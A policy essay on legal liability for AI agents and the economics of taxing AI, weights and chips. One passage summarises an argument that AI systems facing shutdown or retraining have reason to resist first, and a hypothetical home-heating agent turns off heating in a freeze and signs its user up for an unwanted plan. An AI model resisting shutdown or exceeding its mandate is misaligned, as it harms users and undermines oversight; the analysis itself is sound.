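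Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that its conduct did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. The statute creates no new liability and mainly stops arguments like Air Canada's. It covers a company that fine-tunes open weights as well as the original developer.

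The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go much further by classifying AI systems as products under federal law. People and governments could sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. A company that deploys a system would face the same liability as a developer if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. Congress has not passed the bill. Opponents of such laws expect them to slow innovation, but the evidence from other industries is mixed.

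### Borrowing from the law of agency

Some legal scholars think the law should treat AI like an agent, even though software cannot legally be one. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin point out that many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended. In US law, for example, a politician who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. If a chatbot knows and intends nothing, a company could avoid liability by having the chatbot make the statement. Ayres and Balkin would instead hold the people who design, deploy and use AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care in reducing risk. They also borrow from product law, comparing a defamatory chatbot to a defective product.

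Anat Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) applies vicarious liability to AI systems. The person or company that a system acts for would be strictly liable for any harm the system causes, and the system would have no legal personality. Victims could then sue a defendant who chose to use the system and profits from it.

The reasons for holding employers liable for harm their staff cause apply only partly to a company that uses an AI agent. The company chooses the agent's tasks and permissions and can read complete logs of its work, which few employers have for their staff. But it cannot inspect a hosted model's weights, and the developer may replace the model overnight. Liability would encourage the company to limit and check the agent, but would do little about flaws in the weights unless the company could recover its losses from the developer, whose terms usually cap such claims.

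It is also unclear what counts as carelessness by software. Judges could ask whether a competent person would have made the same mistake. That test is easy to understand, but it is harsh on a system that makes fewer but stranger mistakes than a person. Judges could instead compare the system with other AI systems, but this would excuse faults that all of them share. Lior's strict liability would largely avoid the question, but it would make companies pay for some accidents that a human employee could not have prevented either.

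### A frozen pipe

Suppose Quillmere publishes the weights of a small model for anyone to use. Fenmark, an invented software company in Hamburg, trains the model further to make an agent that can control heating and water valves. A German home insurer gives the agent to its policyholders. On a freezing night in 2027, the agent turns off one policyholder's heating to save energy. A pipe bursts and ruins €20,000 of her furniture and €15,000 of stock in the shop below. The agent has also signed her up for a €900 maintenance plan that she didn't want.

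Under product rules, Fenmark pays for the furniture. It made the agent, and a court would probably treat turning off the heating in a freeze as an obvious malfunction and therefore presume a defect, so the policyholder needs no evidence about how Fenmark trained the model. The directive doesn't cover the shop's stock, which the shopkeeper uses only for work, or the €900, which is a purely financial loss.

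The insurer pays under the product rules only if it fails to name Fenmark within a month of being asked. It would also be liable, as a manufacturer, if it had put its own brand on the agent. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses this point for companies that resell agents. An insurer that compensates the policyholder under her home policy can normally take over her claim against Fenmark.

Quillmere is exempt if it published the weights outside any commercial activity. If it published them to attract customers, it could be liable as the maker of a defective component. An expert could test whether the original weights were defective by feeding the temperature readings in Fenmark's logs to them and to Fenmark's version. If only Fenmark's version turns the heating off, the defect probably came from Fenmark's training. If both do, Quillmere could still argue that it never offered a general model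 for running boilers. Anyone can run this test because the weights are public, whereas with a hosted model the victim would need the developer's cooperation or a court order.

If the agent is a service, the victims can recover only if someone was careless. Fenmark would be at fault if it never tested the agent in freezing weather, and the insurer if it ignored earlier complaints. The shopkeeper could then recover too, since ordinary negligence law covers business property. But if Fenmark tested thoroughly and the failure was a surprise, neither victim gets anything.

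If the law treats the agent like an employee, the result depends on whom it was acting for. If it acted for the insurer, the insurer pays for the furniture and the stock, provided a human caretaker who did the same would have been careless. But the policyholder assigned the agent to look after her own home. If it acted for her, she owes the shopkeeper €15,000, and the maintenance plan may bind her as well.

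| Loss | Product | Service | Agent of the insurer | Agent of the policyholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture, €20,000 | Fenmark | Fenmark or the insurer, if careless | The insurer | Nobody |
| Shop stock, €15,000 | Nobody | Fenmark or the insurer, if careless | The insurer | The policyholder |
| Maintenance plan, €900 | Nobody | Usually only someone who broke a contract with her | Probably the insurer | Probably the policyholder |

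Victims could combine claims, because the directive leaves other national rules in place. The last column shows the risk to consumers who run their own agents. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase told its customers on 13 October that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their bank login. The directive would not help these customers recover their losses.

### Suing the agent itself

A law could also make the agent a legal person, like a company, and let victims sue it. The European Parliament asked the Commission in 2017 to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the Commission did not take up the idea. Some US states have ruled it out, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny personhood to animals and to natural features such as lakes. An Ohio bill would go further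 and bar AI systems from owning property or running companies.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make the most developed case for giving AI systems limited legal rights, more to prevent conflict than to compensate victims. If powerful AI systems have goals that differ from ours, and humans may switch them off or retrain them at will, the systems have a reason to resist first, and humans, expecting this, have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm would give both sides more to gain from continued trade than from conflict. An AI system that owned property could also lose it in a lawsuit.

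One objection to holding an agent liable is that it has no assets, so in the example a judgment against Fenmark's agent would be worth nothing to either victim. If the agent were the only defendant, Fenmark could sell risky agents and avoid liability for the harm they caused. Salib and Goldstein could answer that an agent with property rights would earn assets, and that its developer could remain liable as well. But a developer could still give each agent almost no money, as people already do with companies.

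Punishment may not deter an AI agent. A fine works on people because they want the money for something else. An agent might have no goal beyond its current task, and a developer could delete it or start a fresh copy. If a thousand copies of the same weights are running, it isn't clear which of them should pay, or whether a penalty on one would change how the others behave. Training would change their behaviour, but the developer controls training, so it makes more sense to penalise the developer. The argument for giving AI systems rights is stronger for a future system that keeps its own memory and plans over years.

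An AI system without legal personhood may still be able to act through a legal person. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that, under some US state laws, someone could set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that makes an AI system's decisions binding on it, and then leave the company with no human members. The company could own property and be sued, but it might not have enough assets to pay for the harm it caused. Legislators could require such companies to carry insurance, as drivers must. The premium would depend heavily on how well the developer had trained and tested the model, which is a good reason to require the developer to buy the insurance instead.

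## What economic models say about taxing machines, work and rents

Most economists who model how heavily a government should tax machines compared with workers conclude that a tax on machines should be small or zero. They much prefer to tax economic rent, meaning income beyond what is needed to induce an investment or effort. A developer like Quillmere earns rent mainly because nobody else has its weights, so the rent can disappear or pass to someone else if the weights leak.

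### Tax rates on machines and on work

The US corporate tax rate is 21 per cent, but deductions and credits change how much of an investment's return the government takes. Economists combine these rules into a marginal effective tax rate. If a machine has to earn 6 per cent before tax for savers to end up with 5 per cent, tax takes a sixth of the return, an effective rate of about 17 per cent.

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that the effective tax rate on work in the United States was 25.5 to 33.5 per cent. The rate on software and equipment was about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax cuts. Faster deductions explained about half of that fall.

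The 2025 tax law widened the gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) compares the rates for corporations before and after the law. The table assumes a typical mix of shares and debt.

| Corporate investment | Earlier 2025 rules | After the 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment, such as chips | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Ready-made software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% |
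| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% |
| Training staff | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Land | 22.5% | 22.4% |

A negative rate is a subsidy. At a rate of −47.2 per cent, a research project that earns 3.4 per cent before tax can pay savers 5 per cent. Most of this subsidy comes from the research credit, so a training run that gets no credit would face a rate closer to the 1.8 per cent on software.

The tax rate on work has probably changed little, because the 2025 law mostly extended income tax cuts that already applied. Companies can also immediately deduct what they spend on training staff, so training faces the same low rate as software. But workers then pay tax on the wages they earn from those skills.

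### Why an immediate deduction leaves an ordinary return untaxed

The tax rates on software and equipment are close to zero because companies can deduct the whole cost at once. Suppose a company invests $100 and receives $110 a year later, when the interest rate is 10 per cent. It earns what it could have earned by lending the money, so it gains nothing in present value. The table shows the effect of a 21 per cent tax, first with an immediate deduction and then with a deduction a year later.

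| | No tax | Cost deducted at once | Cost deducted a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost today, after any tax saving | $100.00 | $79.00 | $100.00 |
| Tax a year later | $0 | $23.10 | $2.10 |
| Money left a year later | $110.00 | $86.90 | $107.90 |
| Present value of that money | $100.00 | $79.00 | $98.09 |
| Gain or loss | $0 | $0 | −$1.91 |

With an immediate deduction, the company puts in $79 of its own money and gets back $86.90, which is still a 10 per cent return. The government gives up $21 today and collects $23.10 a year later, which is worth $21 today, so it gains nothing. In effect, it has bought a 21 per cent share of the investment at cost. With the later deduction, the company earns only 7.9 per cent and would do better to lend the money.

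The government collects revenue when an investment earns more than the ordinary return. If the $100 brings in $150, the gain in present value is $36.36 without tax and $28.73 with the tax and an immediate deduction, so the government takes 21 per cent of the gain. The company still wants to make the investment, which is why economists favour taxing rents.

This result holds only if the company can use the deduction immediately. A start-up with no other income has to carry its loss forward, and old losses can offset only 80 per cent of its $110 income, leaving $22 taxable. It would pay $4.62 in tax and earn 5.4 per cent that year, with $12 of losses left to use later. A developer that loses money for years therefore pays some tax on its ordinary return, unlike an established company making the same investment.

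Debt, by contrast, lowers the effective tax rate. If the company borrows the $79 at 10 per cent, it can also deduct the $7.90 of interest, saving another $1.66 in tax. An investment with no gain before tax now makes a small profit after tax. Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) puts the rate on corporate equipment at 9.3 per cent if shareholders pay for it and −21.2 per cent if lenders do. This helps companies that buy AI chips mostly with borrowed money, though the law limits how much interest they can deduct.

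### When a tax on machines makes sense

In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government that can tax every final good and every kind of labour at a separate rate should not also tax the things firms use in production. Such a tax makes firms produce less from the same resources, and the government can redistribute income in other ways.

Suppose the insurer's $30,000 agent replaces the claims clerk, who earns $60,000, and the clerk finds another job at $45,000. Leaving payroll tax aside, the insurer saves $30,000 a year and the clerk loses $15,000. The government could tax the insurer's owners or customers $15,000 a year to compensate the clerk in full, and they would still be $15,000 better off. A tax on agents that made the insurer keep the clerk would prevent that gain.

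In practice, governments don't have separate tax rates for clerks and engineers. Two well-known models start from this limit.

Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, divide workers into two groups. Robots replace those who do routine jobs and make the others more productive. The government wants to help routine workers, but it sees what people earn and not which group they belong to. If it is generous to everyone on a low income, some highly paid workers will cut their hours to claim the same help. A robot tax narrows the wage gap between the groups, which makes this less tempting and lets the government be more generous.

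In the model of Rebelo and colleagues, the best robot tax is 5.1 per cent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 per cent in the next and 0.6 per cent in the one after. Workers in the model can't change occupation once they have started work, so the tax falls to zero when those who chose routine jobs before automation have retired. Helping routine workers too generously would discourage younger people, who can still choose an occupation, from learning other skills. A government would find this plan hard to keep to, since in every later decade there would be routine workers it could help by bringing the tax back. Rebelo and colleagues also reject Bill Gates's argument that a robot tax should replace lost taxes on wages, because automation raises total tax revenue in their model.

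Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, assume much less about how production works. Their tax on robots depends mainly on how much robots widen wage gaps. Suppose the government adjusts income tax after each new robot so that people at every income level are as well off as before. If the robot has widened wage gaps, people work slightly less and income tax raises less money. The right tax on the robot equals that lost revenue.

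Costinot and Werning took the wage effects from a study of industrial robots in US regions between 1990 and 2007, and calculated a tax of 4.28 per cent of a robot's price. Other assumptions gave 3.83 to 6.42 per cent. An earlier range of 1 to 3.7 per cent, from their 2018 draft, still circulates because MIT's news office used it in *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022). Werning told Dizikes that supporters of a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off."

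A tax of 4.28 per cent on $100 million of chips would cost $4.28 million, more than the $2.6 million that a company would lose if Congress ended the immediate write-off. But the 4.28 per cent figure is for robots and probably doesn't carry over to AI. In the formula, a given percentage effect on wage gaps justifies a smaller tax when spending on the technology is larger. US workers earned 245 times what firms spent on robots in the year Costinot and Werning used. AI spending is already far larger than robot spending was, and Anthropic alone has signed $321 billion of leases. AI may also affect different workers than robots do. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider manual ones.

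Economists also disagree about how a tax on machines should change over time. In a simple version of Costinot and Werning's model, the tax falls as machines get cheaper, because each extra machine then widens wage gaps less. Uwe Thümmel's work, as summarised in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026), reaches roughly the opposite conclusion, that governments should subsidise automation at first and tax it later, when it is cheap and inequality is greater. In *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026), which uses a model fitted to the US economy, the best robot tax is zero under the main assumptions.

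Acemoglu and colleagues give a different reason for taxing automation, which is that existing taxes are wrong. Suppose a worker costs $100 and takes home $70 after tax, and a machine can do the same job for $95. The firm saves $5 by switching, but the government loses $30 of revenue. If the worker can't find another job and values the free time at about $70, society spends $95 on a machine to free up time worth about $70.

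They calculate that the best rates would be about 18 per cent on labour and 27 per cent on capital, with no special tax on automation. If existing rates can't change, they recommend an automation tax of about 10 per cent, which would stop firms from automating jobs like this one, where the saving is small, and would raise employment by 1.14 per cent. These results depend on uncertain estimates of how strongly saving and work respond to tax. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the tax burden on automation hurts workers* objects that the analysis leaves out what displaced workers go on to produce. This matters most if they find new work quickly. In the example, the switch to the machine would be a clear gain if the worker soon moved to another $100 job.

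### If labour income shrinks

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask what governments should tax if AI takes over most work. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) They derive the maximum share of national output that a tax on wages can raise, *s* / (1 + *εs*), where *s* is labour's share of output and *ε* measures how strongly people cut their hours when the tax rises.

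Labour received about 56 per cent of the income of US private businesses outside farming in 2017. At that share, and with *ε* at 0.5, a wage tax could raise at most 44 per cent of output. All US taxes together raise about 25 per cent. With the same *ε*, a wage tax could barely raise that much if labour's share fell to 29 per cent, and the rate would have to be about 87 per cent. If the share fell to 10 per cent, the tax could raise at most 9.5 per cent of output.

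Acemoglu and colleagues report that labour's share fell from 63 to 56 per cent between 1980 and 2017. At that pace, it would take about 140 years to reach 29 per cent. AI could make the fall much faster, but Korinek and Lockwood describe this as a scenario, not a forecast. Total wages could also rise while labour's share fell, if AI made the economy much larger.

In that scenario, they would rely mainly on consumption taxes. A 25 per cent tax on everything people buy has the same effect as a 20 per cent tax on their wages and existing wealth, since $100 buys $80 of goods either way. A consumption tax doesn't penalise saving, and it still works when people live on dividends. The main limits would be evasion and the cost of running the tax.

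Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax tokens that a person buys for their own use, like any other consumer service, but not tokens that the insurer buys to process claims, because those are an input to production. The token tax in Casar's bill would cover business use too. Korinek and Lockwood would also avoid taxing chips and robots at this stage unless consumption taxes had reached their limits, though they accept that such taxes could steer companies towards inventions that help workers rather than replace them.

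They also consider a later stage in which AI systems own most capital and reinvest their earnings, so little reaches human consumers. Governments would then have to tax the capital itself, at around 4 per cent a year under the simplest assumptions. This scenario depends on AI systems controlling wealth for their own purposes, and no country lets software own property in its own name.

### What copying the weights does to the price

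Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing rents heavily at every stage, including the profits of companies that face little competition. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) adds that economists should separate AI software from the chips and robots it runs on, because taxes on the two have different effects.

Let the price be *p* = *c* + *m*, where *c* is the cost of the chip time, including an ordinary return for the chips' owner, and *m* is the markup that Quillmere can add because only it has the weights. The markup can't exceed how much more customers think Quillmere's model is worth than the next best one. If a rival publishes weights that are just as good, Quillmere's markup disappears even though its own weights are still secret.

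Part of the markup recovers what Quillmere spent on training, and only the remainder is rent. If Quillmere spends *F* on training, including interest, and sells *N* tasks at a markup of *m* each, its rent is *mN* − *F*. Suppose it sells 200 million tasks at $1 each in the year after training, and chip time costs 30 cents per task. The markup is 70 cents per task, or $140 million in total. At 10 per cent interest, Quillmere must recover $110 million for a $100 million training run, which leaves $30 million of rent. Each $1 therefore consists of 30 cents for chips, 55 cents for training and 15 cents of rent.

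Now suppose Quillmere's weights become public. Any company with chips can offer the same task, and competition pushes the price towards 30 cents. The markup falls to zero, and customers save $140 million. Quillmere can't recover the $110 million, and a developer that expected this would not have paid for the run without another reason.

The result is different if hosts can find only enough chips for the same 200 million tasks. The price stays at $1, because at any lower price customers would want more tasks than the chips can run. Hosts bid up the cost of chip time to $1 per task, so the chips' owners collect the 70 cents that Quillmere used to get. Publishing the weights has then moved the money from Quillmere's shareholders to those of the chips' owners.

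A theft need not have either effect. A thief who keeps the file secret has no training cost to recover but still has little reason to charge only 30 cents when Quillmere charges $1. The price would probably fall somewhat, and the thief would take part of the markup.

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer explained why ideas in general cause this problem. A firm that wants to do twice as many tasks needs twice as many chips but not a second set of weights. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of the chips, the chip owners receive all the revenue and nothing is left to pay for the idea. Someone therefore has to charge more than the cost of production, or the money for ideas must come from elsewhere, such as a university or a government. But with a markup, people who would pay 50 cents for a task go without it when the price is $1.

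*AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats training or fine-tuning as a fixed cost for each kind of task, so automation pays only if a company does the task often enough. Quillmere's $200,000 fine-tuning job would add 20 cents per claim for an insurer with a million claims, but $20 for one with 10,000. If many insurers could use the same fine-tuned weights, the small ones could afford them too.

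### Where each tax falls

The next table applies three taxes to Quillmere's example, one at a time, with the number of tasks held at 200 million. Amounts are in millions of dollars of the year after training. The profit tax lets Quillmere deduct training costs immediately, and Quillmere has other profits to set the deduction against.

| | Only Quillmere has the weights | Weights public, plenty of chips | Weights public, chips scarce |
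|---|---|---|---|
| Customers pay | 200 | 60 | 200 |
| Chip owners receive | 60 | 60 | 200 |
| Quillmere's markup | 140 | 0 | 0 |
| Profit tax of 21% raises | 6.3 | −23.1 | 6.3 |
| Token tax of 5% of the price raises | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Tax of 5% on chip rental for these tasks raises | 3 | 3 | 10 |

The profit tax falls only on rent. While Quillmere has exclusive control, the tax takes 21 per cent of the $30 million, or $6.3 million. If the weights become public and chips are plentiful, the government has paid for 21 per cent of the training run through the deduction and gets nothing back. If the weights become public and chips are scarce, it still collects $6.3 million, because the chips' owners now earn the markup and pay tax on it.

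A token tax falls on the whole price, including the part that pays for training. If Quillmere can't raise its price, a 5 per cent tax takes $10 million of its $30 million rent, and training the model is still worthwhile. Above 15 per cent, the tax takes more than the rent, and the developer would have done better not to train the model. Once the weights are public and chips are plentiful, the price includes no markup from which to pay the tax, so customers pay it. The token tax then raises as much as the chip tax, because the price covers only chip time.

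The chip tax raises the same $3 million whether or not the weights are public, as long as chips are plentiful. But it makes every use of chips more expensive, including the $60 million of computing in the next training run. If chips are scarce, the tax falls on their owners' rent and does little harm at first. Korinek and Lockwood warn against heavily taxing something whose supply looks fixed if people could make more of it. That applies to chips, since a heavy tax would discourage companies from building more.

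The figures for public weights would be higher if lower prices led people to use more AI. If usage doubled at 30 cents, the token tax and the chip tax would each raise $6 million. But hosts may not compete as hard as the example assumes, and K3's first-day prices aren't enough evidence to tell.

### Whether there are rents to tax

There may not be much rent to tax. OpenAI's gross profit in 2025 was less than its research spending in 2024, so its models had not yet recovered their cost, let alone earned a rent. Anthropic did far better.

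Even Anthropic's figures don't prove that it earns a rent in the economists' sense. Suppose two developers each spend $100 million on a model, and a year later one takes in $220 million and the other nothing. Together they have earned the ordinary 10 per cent return. The successful developer's large profit need not be a rent, because nobody would have funded either developer without the chance of that result. An extra tax on the winner alone would push the average return below 10 per cent. A tax that lets companies deduct their spending immediately avoids this if both can use their deductions. At a 21 per cent rate, the government gives up $42 million at the start and collects $46.2 million a year later, which is worth the same at a 10 per cent return.

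Rents from weights are easier to move abroad than data centres are. Governments therefore have to choose between taxing profits, which does little harm to investment but is easier to avoid, and taxing chips, which is harder to avoid but discourages companies from buying them.

Some economists would have the public own shares in AI companies instead. Korinek and Lockwood favour government investment funds and schemes that give every citizen shares, because these pay out more if AI turns out to be very profitable. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholars Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz propose a tax that companies pay in shares, which is close to what Sanders's bill would do. A fund that held shares only in AI developers could lose value if model weights were leaked or openly released. If Quillmere's weights became public while chips were scarce, its shares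 would fall and those of the chips' owners would rise, so the fund would need shares in both.

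## What past changes in tax, secrecy and liability rules did

No country has reclassified model weights and measured the result. The nearest evidence comes from past changes to the rules on research, software, equipment, secrets and risky products. Most studies of these changes compare affected companies with similar unaffected ones. If research spending falls by 2 per cent in the affected group and rises by 3 per cent in the other, the estimated effect is a fall of about 5 per cent. This method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Because it measures only the difference between them, it can miss effects on both.

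### Making companies expense research

US companies could once choose whether to capitalise research and development, but a 1974 FASB rule made them expense nearly all of it. Managers of companies that capitalised had told FASB that they would cut research if they had to expense it, because their reported profit would fall. In most economic models the rule would not affect research, because it changed neither the companies' cash nor their tax.

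Horwitz and Kolodny (1981), in *The FASB, the SEC, and R&D*, found that research spending fell at 43 small high-technology companies, and the finance officers they surveyed said the same. A study by Dukes, Dyckman and Elliott found no significant effect at 24 companies that had to switch to expensing, compared with similar companies that had always expensed. Oswald, Simpson and Zarowin (2016), in *Capitalization vs Expensing and the Behavior of R&D Expenditures*, review these and later studies. Research spending does seem to have fallen at small companies, but the rule may not have caused the fall. The companies that had to switch were already less profitable, the rule came during a recession, and some of them had begun cutting research before it.

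Oswald and colleagues then studied a change in the opposite direction. From 2005, British listed companies had to follow international standards, which made them capitalise development costs that passed the tests in IAS 38. They compared 137 companies that had always expensed these costs with 53 that had always capitalised them, over three years on each side of the change. Research spending at the companies that switched rose by about 3 per cent of sales relative to the others, a large increase for companies that typically spent 7 per cent of sales on research.

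It is odd that companies which could have capitalised voluntarily spent more once capitalisation became compulsory. A former partner at the accounting firm PwC told Oswald and colleagues that investors had seen voluntary capitalisation as a sign of weakness, and that compulsion removed that stigma. But the main comparison leaves out 167 companies that never capitalised anything under the new rules. A company with a promising project to capitalise was probably raising its spending anyway, so the 3 per cent may partly reflect which companies stayed in the sample.

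Japan moved the other way in 2000, when it made companies expense all research. Motohashi, Takada and Tseng (2025), in *R&D Accounting and Innovation Signaling*, studied 1,916 listed companies, about 11 per cent of which had capitalised some research in the early 1990s. After the change, the companies that had capitalised research applied for more patents than those that had always expensed it, but the patents were of moderately lower quality, judged partly by how often later patents cited them. Motohashi and colleagues think that companies short of cash had capitalised only their best projects to show shareholders which ones were good, and that the new rule removed this reason to favour quality. Loss-making and heavily indebted companies account for much of the result. Japan's banking crisis of 1997 and 1998 would have hit the same companies hardest, so the effect of the accounting rule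 is hard to isolate.

These studies suggest that accounting rules can change what some companies spend, mainly small ones that depend on their reported profit. They give little reason to think that capitalising weights would make large developers train more. OpenAI expenses its training costs and still more than doubled its research spending in 2025.

### Whether capitalised software informs investors

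A separate US rule, now ASC 985-20, has let companies capitalise some of the cost of software for sale since the mid-1980s. *The Value-Relevance of Intangibles* (Aboody and Lev, 1998) examined 163 software companies from 1987 to 1995 to see whether the capitalised amounts were useful to investors, by testing whether they moved with share prices and later profits. The study had no comparison group of companies unaffected by the rule.

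Companies that capitalised more software spending than the year before had higher share returns that year and higher profits over the next two. A dollar of software on the balance sheet was associated with about 57 cents of share price, against $2.19 for a dollar of other net assets. The gap was much smaller among the quarter of companies that capitalised most, at $1.33 for software and $1.77 for other net assets. Investors therefore seem to have treated capitalised software as a real but doubtful asset.

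This is weaker evidence for capitalising weights than it seems. Companies had a lot of freedom over how much to capitalise, and smaller, less profitable and more indebted ones capitalised more. Investors may also have learned that a product was succeeding from its launch rather than from the capitalised cost reported at the same time. The rule also covered only costs incurred after technological feasibility, which a large model reaches late in training.

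The industry turned against the rule anyway, and in 1996 its trade association asked FASB to abolish it, arguing that the figures didn't help investors. Aboody and Lev found another possible motive. Capitalising raised the typical company's reported profit substantially until 1992, but growth in development spending then slowed, and by 1995 amortisation of earlier projects cancelled out the benefit. AI developers might likewise favour capitalisation while their training budgets are growing and lose interest when growth slows.

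### Delaying the deduction for research

The best recent evidence on tax comes from a rule that made US companies deduct domestic research costs over five years, starting with tax years that began in 2022. A company whose tax year ended in December 2022 had to follow the rule, while one whose year ended that September did not. In *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D*, Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2025) compared 918 listed companies whose years ended in December with 93 whose years ended in September, October or November.

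The rule raised profitable companies' cash tax payments by roughly half, an increase equal to about 10 per cent of pre-tax profit. Research spending fell, as the table shows.

| Companies | Fall in research spending in the first year |
|---|---|
| All | 4.5% |
| Most research-intensive third | 11.6% |
| Those operating only in the US | 11.4% |
| Those whose operations were using up cash | 14.0% |
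| Those most likely to be short of finance, judged by size and age | 26.1% |

The average fall is about what the economic models predict. At an 8 per cent discount rate, the five-year schedule raises the after-tax cost of $100 of research from $79 to about $82.60, or 4.6 per cent, and spending fell by a similar percentage. A shortage of cash probably explains the larger falls, of 12 to 26 per cent, which are hard to explain by the deduction's lower present value. Companies that had to pay tax much sooner and couldn't borrow had less to spend on research. Companies with easier access to money mostly kept their research going and cut share buybacks and equipment spending instead.

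The estimates are less precise than the percentages make them look. The comparison group is small, and the study covers only the first year, when many companies still expected Congress to repeal the rule. When Cowx and colleagues limited the affected companies to those that had disclosed capitalised research, the estimate was the same size but no longer statistically significant. Their figure for the total fall among research-intensive companies rose from $12.2 billion in a 2024 draft to $18.0 billion in a 2025 draft.

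The rule's effect on an AI developer depends on whether the developer would have a taxable profit before counting research costs. In 2024, OpenAI's costs other than research were $4.67 billion and its revenue was $3.70 billion, so the rule probably didn't increase its tax that year. Quillmere would have owed tax in 2023 despite spending more than it earned, which makes it much more like the companies that cut research. Developers' spending has grown so fast for other reasons that comparing it before and after Congress reversed the rule would show little about the effect of tax.

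### Faster write-offs and factory jobs

The immediate write-off for equipment, known as bonus depreciation, has existed in some form for most of the time since 2001. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) uses confidential census data on manufacturing plants from 1997 to 2011 to test whether the write-off led plants to replace workers. An immediate deduction is worth more for equipment that would otherwise be deducted slowly, so some plants gain more than others. The study compares the third of plants that gained most with the rest.

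The plants that gained most increased their investment by 15.8 per cent relative to the others, and by 2011 they employed 9.5 per cent more people. The number of production workers, who operate the machines, rose by 11.5 per cent. Productivity did not rise. Average earnings fell by 2.7 per cent, which Curtis and colleagues put down to the new workers being younger and less educated on average. Curtis and colleagues attribute about 90 per cent of the extra production jobs to the plants making more because cheaper equipment lowered their costs.

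This is hard to reconcile with models such as that of Rebelo and colleagues, in which machines replace routine workers. It also weakens Acemoglu and colleagues' concern that low taxes on equipment cost jobs. The gains were even larger in industries that were more likely to adopt robots. But the comparison is between plants, and a plant that expands may take customers from one that doesn't. Curtis and colleagues found similar results in data on whole industries within states, so shifts in customers between plants are less likely to explain all of the gains. However, some studies comparing regions have found fewer jobs where there were more robots, and Costinot and Werning based their robot tax on such evidence.

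The Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* cites an official estimate that permanently restoring the full immediate deduction would cost $363 billion over ten years. It also reports that small and cash-constrained companies respond most, which fits the results for research.

### Stronger protection for secrets

In 1981, US states began adopting the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that generally strengthened the protection of secrets. Because states adopted it in different years, researchers can compare companies by how much the law had changed where they did their research. Png (2017) made this comparison in *Law and Innovation* using data from 1979 to 1998, and found that the average pharmaceutical company spent 3.2 per cent more on research after the change and the average computer company 3.1 per cent more. Makers of soap and industrial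 machinery did not change their spending significantly.

This supports Romer's argument that companies need some exclusivity to pay for ideas, though the effect is small. Png (2017), in *Secrecy and Patents*, found a much larger effect on patents, with the same law reducing companies' patents by 38.6 per cent after one year. States might have passed the law because local companies already preferred secrecy, so he used their adoption of three other uniform laws to separate the law's effect from that preference. A patent has to explain the invention, so with fewer patents the public learned less, even though companies did slightly more research. Ganglmair and Reimers (2024), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, found that patents on processes fell most. Outsiders can examine a product but usually can't see how the company made it.

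Some states also let an employer stop a former employee from taking a job in which they would inevitably use its secrets. *Trade Secrets and Innovation* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay) compared inventors in states that adopted this doctrine with inventors elsewhere and found that the doctrine harmed innovation. A 2018 post on the legal blog Written Description cites the result as some support for California's rejection of the doctrine. A 2016 federal law lets each state decide whether to apply it.

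However, the study by Contigiani and colleagues measures innovation by patents, and Png's results suggest that companies patent less when secrecy protection is stronger. Some of the fall could therefore come from companies keeping inventions secret. The evidence suggests that letting engineers move helps innovation, but it would be more convincing if it included a measure other than patents.

### Suppliers of medical implants

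In the 1980s Vitek made jaw implants, each coated with about five cents' worth of a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. The implants began to break up, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which could afford to pay. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but spent ten years and more than $40 million doing so.

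DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In one survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers. Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices across 2,696 narrow categories from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the lawsuits had started. Implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to other devices. Patenting of polymers did not fall, because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business.

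Galasso and Luo checked whether patenting might have fallen because patients had become afraid of implants, or because implant makers feared being sued themselves. They compared American companies with foreign ones that sold in the same market but could buy materials elsewhere. The American companies' patenting fell further, which points to the loss of supplies as the cause. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting began to recover four or five years later, which fits this explanation, but the delay leaves room for others.

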